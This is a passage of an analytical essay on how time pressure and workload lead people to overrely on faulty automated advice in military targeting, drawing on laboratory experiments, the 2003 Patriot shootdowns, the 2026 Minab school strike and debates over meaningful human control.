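Time pressure was also mild. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it. No new threat could appear during the pause, whereas a real convoy commander would have to keep watching for threats while deciding. Before the pause, the other tasks could still have caused participants to miss or forget an update from command. Consistent with this, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions in the second experiment, though memory accounted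 for only about 8 percent of the variation.

### Advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested reliance on automation in simulated life-or-death decisions, using a robot whose advice was random. In the first of two experiments, 135 people on a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

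The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and a humanoid robot explained that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. After the participant answered, the robot agreed half of the time and disagreed half of the time, regardless of who was right. The participant could then change her answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 percent of cases. In 62 percent, they reversed the decision to fire or hold fire that their first answer implied. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54 percent of the time. These figures imply that they changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for the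 bad advice.

A random opinion contains no information, so the ideal reliance level in Guo and colleagues' terms was 0, but the actual level was 0.58. Participants could not tell that the robot's opinions were random, because nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. The robot had also introduced itself as a machine programmed to process images. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 55 percent chance of being right and assumes the robot is right 75 percent of the time. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, she should give the robot's answer a 71 percent chance of being correct. Switching would then be reasonable given her mistaken belief about the robot's accuracy.

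The confidence ratings fit this explanation. Participants who changed their answers had been less sure of them (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept theirs (66). Changing the answer did not make them more confident, so they seem to have followed the robot while still doubting the result. This resembles reliance without much trust, but trust also mattered, since people who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

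When the robot agreed and participants kept their answers, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot agreed or disagreed at random. An operator who uses a poor aid as a second opinion may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. People followed the robot as often when it was projected on a screen as when it was physically present. A second experiment compared virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they looked and behaved. Participants again changed their minds most of the time when a robot disagreed with them, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

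The experiments show that people can follow useless advice about killing even when they have plenty of time, since participants could study the picture for as long as they liked before answering. They do not show how overload would affect this reliance. The participants were not operators under combat load, and the researchers did not intend the task to reproduce military procedures for identifying targets. The participants also had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice, whereas a trained analyst would have evidence to examine.

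#### Cadets and a familiar adviser

Operators may learn how far to trust a system over months of working with it, and researchers cannot observe this in a single laboratory session. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a course on military strategy. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. Both kinds helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

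At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, which caused the fewest deaths overall. After a first choice, they read their adviser's recommendation to minimize total deaths and chose again. They then read the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

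The first piece of advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49 percent) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48 percent). Of these 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Long experience with a machine therefore did not lead the cadets to dismiss its advice, but they did not give it noticeably more weight than a person's.

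No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choices only because the researchers asked again. The question also had no correct answer, so a cadet who changed her mind after reading a moral argument may have been thinking well, unlike someone who makes a factual mistake by accepting a wrong label on an airliner. The study provides evidence about how much a familiar adviser influences people, but not about whether they catch its errors when they are busy.

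### Missing research

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that few US military research programs on AI or autonomy directly studied trust in human-machine teams. Most tried to make the technology more trustworthy, for example by making it more reliable or better at explaining itself. The review describes this work as necessary but insufficient, because how people use a system also depends on their attitudes and the conditions they work in.

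Konaev and colleagues called for experiments under operational conditions and for research on trust and cognitive workload together. The aviator study examined both, but it took place in a laboratory and its participants reported low workloads. None of these military studies tested trained operators who knew that a system was faulty and had too little time to check it.

The review also found that much of the evidence concerned ordinary automation or older expert systems, and that research on AI was scarcer. Results were hard to compare because some researchers measured trust with questionnaires, some recorded brain activity or facial expressions, and others observed whether people took a system's advice.

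Attitudes toward AI may also vary among allied forces. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China and 25 percent in the United States said they trusted AI. They warn that similar differences between allies could hinder joint operations if some commanders were more reluctant than others to use AI. But in another study they mention, Americans had the most positive views of robots. If trust predicts behavior as poorly as it did among the aviators, surveys may not show which forces would rely on a faulty system under pressure.

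A military exercise could be a better test. Researchers could tell half of the crews that their software had become less reliable, vary the number of objects each crew had to handle, and insert a known number of wrong recommendations. Ranes and colleagues recommend larger samples and a wider range of reliability and difficulty, which would help find the point at which operators start to change how much they rely on a system.

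## What happened in military operations

In war, trained people use automated systems when lives are at stake and time is short, conditions that no laboratory fully reproduces. But nobody varies the operators' workload for comparison or asks them to rate their trust in the system, and the public usually learns about a system's mistakes only after people have died. This makes finding out why an operator relied on a faulty system much harder than in an experiment.

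### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified, killing three people.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot's two modes. In semiautomatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and guidance from 2002 made it the default. The stated reason was that operators facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide.

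In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semiautomatic mode and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified track, which is a commission error. The British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is much longer than the time limits in the countdown experiments, but holding fire also seemed dangerous because such a missile might be heading for their own radar.

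The crews don't seem to have distrusted Patriot. It had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and critics said the Army's training emphasized rote drills over judgment. Kahn and colleagues report that operators became biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The shootdowns are therefore good evidence that trained operators can follow a wrong classification, but not that overload makes people follow a system they distrust.

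In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed a series of human and machine failures. It found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. More time might have helped the crews, but they would still have had the same misleading display and little practice in questioning it.

### How the Army and Navy use similar systems

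The Navy's AEGIS system defends ships much as Patriot defends bases and troops, and it can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the services use similar automation so differently. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft may malfunction. If an aircraft does not respond, the manual recommends sending as many air units as possible to investigate.

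The manual makes an exception, however, when time is short and no correct response arrives: the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. Sailors who had learned to doubt the equipment would then have to treat the lack of a correct response as evidence of a threat.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

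The crew would have done better to rely on the automation. Their mistake does not quite fit the usual idea of disuse, because they seem to have misread the information under stress rather than considered and rejected it. Still, the mistake is hard to reconcile with the claim that overloaded people simply rely on their systems.

The comparison suggests that an organization's doctrine and training can push operators toward or away from automation, even when the technology is nearly the same. It does not test how much load matters, because Kahn and colleagues leave workload and time constraints out of their study. It also rests on a handful of accidents. The cautious manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster more than what the crew had learned beforehand.

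### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. American military investigators concluded early on that US forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

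#### Old data and bypassed warnings

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the compound and that it had its own entrances. A playground and sports markings had appeared years before the strike.

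*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 that drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon's review. The officials said that at least some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but that the information never reached the main targeting database. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data, according to a press report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

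Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

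If the sources are right, people in a hurry acted on information they had good reason to doubt. The Minab case would then support the view that pressure makes people rely on sources they distrust better than the Patriot shootdowns do. But the commanders may not have believed that the warnings mattered for this target. The warnings were also about the age of the intelligence, not the software that processed it, and someone could trust the software completely while knowing that a record in it was old.

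A check was probably worth making by the inequality pL > vt. The warnings raised p, the chance of an error, and the loss L included the lives of everyone in a wrongly listed building. Analysts could have checked by looking at recent images, in which the playground was visible. Only an extreme shortage of their time could justify skipping the check.

The American planners also had more control over timing than an air-defense crew has. The Patriot crew could not delay its response to an incoming missile, whereas the planners could have left a doubtful building off the first day's list. However, a UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If the planners were targeting the commander, they had more reason to hurry, because a person, unlike a naval base, may leave within minutes. They also had more reason to find out who else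 was in the building.

#### The pace of the campaign

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives reported totals of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the 38 days. These averages don't measure how long anyone had for each decision, because many people worked in parallel and planners can prepare a target long before a war begins. At Minab, the greatest time pressure may have been on the people who compiled the target list rather than on whoever gave the final approval.

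Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The Air Force's special operations chief described a clearer benefit, crediting AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew flying toward a missile battery benefits greatly from a faster warning, even if the warning is sometimes wrong.

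#### What the software did

The Maven Smart System, a program from the technology company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that it identified high-priority targets and helped to choose weapons for them. Anthropic's language model Claude provided what the Washington Institute calls an additional reasoning layer.

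Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post article that also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

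These accounts can all be true. If the database lists a school as a military building, a program that works as designed may recommend attacking it, and a person may then approve the attack. A person's approval does not rule out excessive reliance on the software, since operators also approved some of the mistaken Patriot launches. To judge whether the person who approved the strike relied too much on the software, we would need to know what they saw on the screen and whether they looked at anything else.

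Published figures on Maven's accuracy are of little help here. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. A program this inaccurate is a bad guide unless haste makes the analysts even less accurate. But the figures are at least two years older than the war, and they measure how well the software recognizes objects in images, whereas the known fault at Minab was an out-of-date record of what a building was for.

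#### What investigators concluded

The Pentagon's unpublished review found a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to the officials in Bloomberg's investigation. The Decoder also describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, a delayed replacement for one of them and a missed note that identified a target as a school.

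The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not sufficiently verified its intelligence before the strike on the school, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission found that this went beyond negligence, because US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), for example, disputes the mission's legal conclusion that the attack was a war crime. The United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information.

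If the mission is right about what US forces knew, someone knew of the risk and went ahead, so lack of time to notice the danger cannot fully explain the strike. Lack of time could still explain why nobody resolved the doubt, but striking despite the doubt would be a decision to accept a risk to other people, unlike an overloaded operator forgetting a warning.

President Trump said in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a school. He later accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon still had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent inquiry had replaced that review, and was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

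#### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a program begun in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

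Staff cuts increase the workload of each remaining person. If such a team had to examine all of the first day's 1,000 targets within 24 hours, without sleeping, ten people would have about 14 minutes for each target, but one person would have less than a minute and a half. The actual team may never have had this task, so the figures only illustrate how a staffing decision, rather than the enemy, can create time pressure.

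### More automated checking after Minab

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders still make those decisions.

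Automated checks could help a great deal by making doubtful records quicker to find. A program that compares a target list with an ordinary online map might flag a school that a tired analyst would miss. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases, so someone has to act on what it flags.

False alarms could also become a problem, as they did with the baggage aid. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian buildings by mistake, and that the software flags nine of them along with 10 percent of the other 990 targets. Of the 108 flags, only one in 12 would be right. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one analyst 18 hours, or six analysts three hours. That delay would be small for a planned campaign but might be too long for an urgent strike.

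A better warning system also does not stop commanders from bypassing warnings. If CNN's sources are right, the databases had already warned that the intelligence was old. In Skitka's flight simulation, prompting people to verify each instruction did not reduce how often they followed wrong ones. Central Command's stricter review procedures may therefore matter more than the new flags, but only if commanders cannot waive the reviews when they are in a hurry.

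### Earlier uses of AI in targeting

The US military began using Maven's image-recognition software in Iraq and Syria in December 2017 and brought it to a base in Somalia the same month. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

This does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare civilian deaths in strikes with and without them. The intensity of the fighting or the rules for approving strikes may also have changed. Maven's integration lead described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time, which suggests that looser supervision could have contributed. Still, the finding is evidence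 against assuming that better image recognition automatically protects civilians.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

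Here Maven correctly alerted busy people to a vehicle they had overlooked, as a good alert should. If the men were civilians, the fatal mistake was to treat them as a threat. Shabibi does not report what Maven's output implied about whether they were a threat. Even an accurate alert can lead to a bad decision if the people who receive it have no time to find out what the detection means.

According to the Washington Institute, Israel has also used AI-assisted systems, including one called Lavender, to combine intelligence and recommend targets. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and the officers said they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists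 and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify every target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, this case closely matches that of relying on a system known to be faulty after only a brief check. Being right nine times in ten would also be slightly too low to justify acting in the earlier example, where a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. But the officers also said that their superiors did not require a more thorough check, so they might have spent 20 seconds on a name even if they had had an hour.

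### Separating overload from other causes

It may be impossible to divide the blame for the error in the Minab case between haste and bad data, because both may have been necessary. If the database had been accurate, the school would probably not have been on the target list, even with the rush to provide targets. A careful check would probably have removed it despite the inaccurate database. It is more useful to ask which change would have prevented the strike. More time would have done so only if someone had used it to look at recent images.

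Some of the other causes also worked by creating overload. Staff cuts leave more targets for each person, and a commander who wants a thousand targets struck in a day sets everyone else's workload. Daly's participants could not control the number of aircraft in their simulation, but in a planned campaign, the senior officers who accept unverified targets can also be the ones who set the pace. They may not be overloaded themselves, even if their subordinates are.

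These cases also come from a biased sample. Reports cover operators who followed a faulty system and killed the wrong people, but rarely those who were just as busy and caught the error. Most reports also omit the times when a hurried crew was right to rely on an imperfect system. The total of 13,000 targets does not correct this bias, because nobody has published how many of them carried warnings about old data, how many of those warnings analysts checked, or how many targets they removed.

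The Pentagon may have the records needed for a better test of whether overload led commanders to approve targets unchecked. It could compare targets with similar warnings on the busiest and quietest days of the campaign. If commanders approved the same share unchecked on both, overload would be a poor explanation, and their rules or habits would be a better one. If the share was higher on the busiest days, even among the same commanders working from the same database, the case for overload would be much stronger. The comparison would still have to account for the most urgent targets falling on the busiest days.

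## Whether approval by an overloaded human is real control

People approved some of the mistaken Patriot launches and, according to CNN's sources, the strike on the school in Minab, so humans were formally in control. Critics say such control is only nominal when the person has no time or means to check what she approves. Others argue that people can keep real control through a system's design, its staffing and the decisions they make before it runs. Both sides accept that hurried approval is a weak safeguard, but they disagree about whether anything can replace a considered human judgment just before the software's output takes effect.

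### Control in name only

In a 2016 chapter on human supervisory control of weapons, the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished five ways of dividing the work between a person and software:

- A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
- Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
- Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
- Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
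- Software selects a target and attacks without any human involvement.

Sharkey accepts having a person choose targets from a list only if the person has time to deliberate about each one. He objects to having a person merely approve a target the software selected, because automation bias leads people to accept that selection. A veto with a time limit has the same problem and also rushes the person.

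The difference between approval and veto matters most under overload. The air-defense operator has to leave at least 15 of her 40 labels unchecked. If the system acts only with her approval, nothing happens to those objects unless she approves them without checking. If it acts unless she vetoes, it acts on all the unchecked labels, including the wrong ones.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a similar objection outside the military. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He adds that requiring a human in the process can do harm by reassuring the public about software that an agency perhaps shouldn't use at all. Green would make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that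 the planned oversight works in practice.

Witnesses warned Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The notice for a 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, mentions "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point says that the person working with a military AI system rarely has the expertise to audit its output, and that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand its logic.

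A simple measure can make the charge of "control in name only" more precise:

discrimination = Pr(approve | recommendation is right) − Pr(approve | recommendation is wrong).

The calm operator in the earlier invented example followed 95 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, so her score is 0.35. The hurried operator followed about 99 and 90 percent, for a score of 0.09. Someone who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin scores 0. Accepting nearly everything may still be the best use of the hurried operator's time under load. But her approval hardly depends on whether the software is right, so it protects very few people from the software's mistakes.

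An approval rate doesn't show this score, because a careful reviewer would also approve everything on a list with no errors. To measure it, someone has to slip known errors into the reviewer's queue, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

More time would not always give a reviewer real control. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were not rushed, but they had only a fading memory to rely on and usually deferred to the robot. A reviewer therefore needs both time and independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the building she is being asked to approve as a target.

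### Control through earlier decisions

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a dispute over whether every attack needs its own human decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replies that commanders can keep control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack, as long as they followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to use the weapon.

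Collision avoidance in airliners shows why Roorda's position is plausible. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their automated systems coordinate an escape. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to these systems by default, although they can override them. The aircraft still seem to be under human control at that moment, because engineers, regulators and pilots decided in advance, without time pressure, when to trust the systems.

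The Defense Department describes its own software in similar terms. In written testimony to House lawmakers, Stanley (2026) credits Maven's success to engineers who worked alongside its military users and built tools around how people make decisions under the pressure of endless data. The testimony also reports that the number of users grew fourfold and the amount of AI data they consume each day grew eightfold. If both figures cover the same period, the daily data per user doubled. The increase might help users make better-informed decisions, or it might give each of them more to check.

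Decisions made in advance keep humans in control only while the facts behind them hold. They are a good substitute for a late check when sensors can track those facts, as a collision-avoidance system does when it detects another aircraft on a converging path. When the facts can change unnoticed, they are a poor substitute, and neither an image-recognition program nor a target database detects that a compound has become a school. At Minab, people had prepared the target in advance, as Roorda recommends, but the information was out of date.

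### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control, whatever position humans have in it. They adapt these conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. She is excused because her behavior does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to combinations of people and machines.

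#### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. It borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose an officer uses a method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks their presence if it would report children when they are there and would not when they aren't, which requires more than being right once.

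A well-known image classifier reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, when a program labels a building military because a database lists it that way, the label depends on the database entry rather than on how the building is used.

Applied to the air-defense operator, the condition concerns what she and the software do together. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, c the share that she checks, and d the chance that a check catches an error. If she chooses at random which labels to check, the share of objects on which a wrong label goes through is

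e × (1 − cd).

She can check 25 of her forty objects (c = 0.625). If her checks catch every wrong label (d = 1) and one label in five is wrong, three of the forty objects (7.5 percent) go through with wrong labels. If she had few enough objects to check them all, no errors would go through, so load alone can determine how well the combination tracks the facts.

Deciding how much tracking is enough is partly a moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in practice we may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Three errors in forty might be tolerable when the objects are incoming missiles and the errors waste interceptors, but not when some of the objects are airliners.

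#### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold her to account for those effects. She need not be the operator or be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver cannot drive responsibly at the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

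The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though the organization as a whole has the necessary knowledge.

They also doubt that following official procedures is enough, because commanders may be overloaded too. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is compared with one that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and how well they have trained. Referring the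 decision to a commander does not help if the commander has as little time as the operator.

The overloaded operator can meet the tracing condition while she and her software fail the tracking condition. She knows that about one label in five is wrong and that people will blame her if an airliner goes down, but she can't find out in time which labels are wrong. Better training about the software's weaknesses would improve her understanding, which is already good, but it wouldn't give her more time for each object.

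Van den Hoven argues that operators have a further duty before the work begins. A pilot should make sure, or have someone else make sure, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. An operator or her commander could ask before a shift how many objects she can check and what the system will do with the rest. Designers have a duty to make such an inquiry possible, for example by publishing error rates and how long a check takes.

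On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, so showing that a human had control does not show that the system was safe. For example, a commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Likewise, a senior officer who sets a pace too fast for checking, and knows what will follow, may be in control of the results even if the people who click to approve are not.

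### Minutes for each decision

A rough calculation shows whether an organization could have given each approval serious attention:

minutes per decision = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ decisions.

The table applies it to 1,000 decisions in 24 hours. The staffing is hypothetical.

| Reviewers | Hours each person works | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.9 |
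| 2 | 8 | 1.0 |

Nobody reviews targets well for 24 hours without a break, so the figures for eight-hour shifts are more realistic. Requiring two people to examine every target separately halves the time for each examination. By the same formula, an organization that wants 30 minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets in a day needs 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

Dividing the time by the number of targets in this way is misleading if the targets were prepared in advance. Ten people who spent 20 eight-hour days on the same 1,000 targets would have had 96 minutes for each. On the day of the attack, they would only need to check what had changed, though that may be the most important check.

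An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. Two people working around the clock have 2,880 minutes a day. If 900 of the targets need only a minute each, the other 100 can have nearly 20 minutes each. Whether this is safe depends on knowing which 100 are doubtful, and warnings about old data would help only if someone used them to choose those targets. The calculation is most useful for identifying promises that can't be kept. If a proper check takes half an hour and the staffing allows an average of three minutes per target, the organization cannot be checking every target properly, even if its policy requires it.

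### Remedies that researchers have tested

#### Showing the software's reasoning

A more transparent display, which shows more of how the software reached its advice, might let people check the advice faster. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in their drone-assignment experiment. People with the more transparent display used the advice more accurately, trusted it more and found it easier to use. But the display did not offset the effect of having less time, 12 seconds instead of 25, perhaps because people in a hurry cannot take in everything on a fuller display.

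Another experiment with operators of several uncrewed vehicles, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, found that transparency improved performance without adding to workload or response time. Earlier studies had found such increases. A designer can't assume either result for a new display and has to test the display at the pace people will use it.

Operators may also choose not to use what a display shows, since checking less can be a way to manage workload, as Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out.

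#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants in their experiment chose healthier replacements for ingredients in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the system's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed some. They liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

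This experiment involved no time pressure. Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments did, and they also suggest that advice works better when it comes after a person's own judgment. But waiting 30 seconds for each of forty labels would take 20 minutes, and the air-defense operator has only 200 seconds. Even without a forced wait, deciding before seeing the advice may be practical only for a few consequential choices, such as whether to fire, while the software handles the rest of the queue without her.

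#### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation takes over more of the work when a person's load is high and hands it back when the load falls. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), Wilson and Russell used bodily signals to detect when drone operators had a high mental workload, and helped them at those moments. Operators performed better than they did with no help or with help at random times, and better still when the researchers set the trigger separately for each operator.

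If the software is unreliable, however, adaptive automation gives it more authority when the person is least able to catch its mistakes. It might be safer to automate a different task at those moments, such as routine messages, and leave the operator free to check the labels.

Handing work back to people can also keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation, then returned the task to manual control for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, participants were better at noticing its failures. They were doing other tasks at the same time, so this remedy too has some support under load. But the manual work adds to the load while it lasts, so it belongs in a quiet period or in training.

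#### Training with deliberate failures

Letting people see software fail often has more effect than telling them it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people and a simulated life-support system in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). During training, half the participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that errors were possible. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

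The participants had side tasks but no severe time pressure, so the experiment does not show whether the habit of checking survives overload. The inequality pL > vt gives some reason to doubt that it does, because seeing failures corrects a person's estimate of p, the chance that the advice is wrong, but does not change v or t. Failure training should help most where people check too little because they trust the software too much, and least where they already distrust it but are too busy to check.

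#### Limits on load

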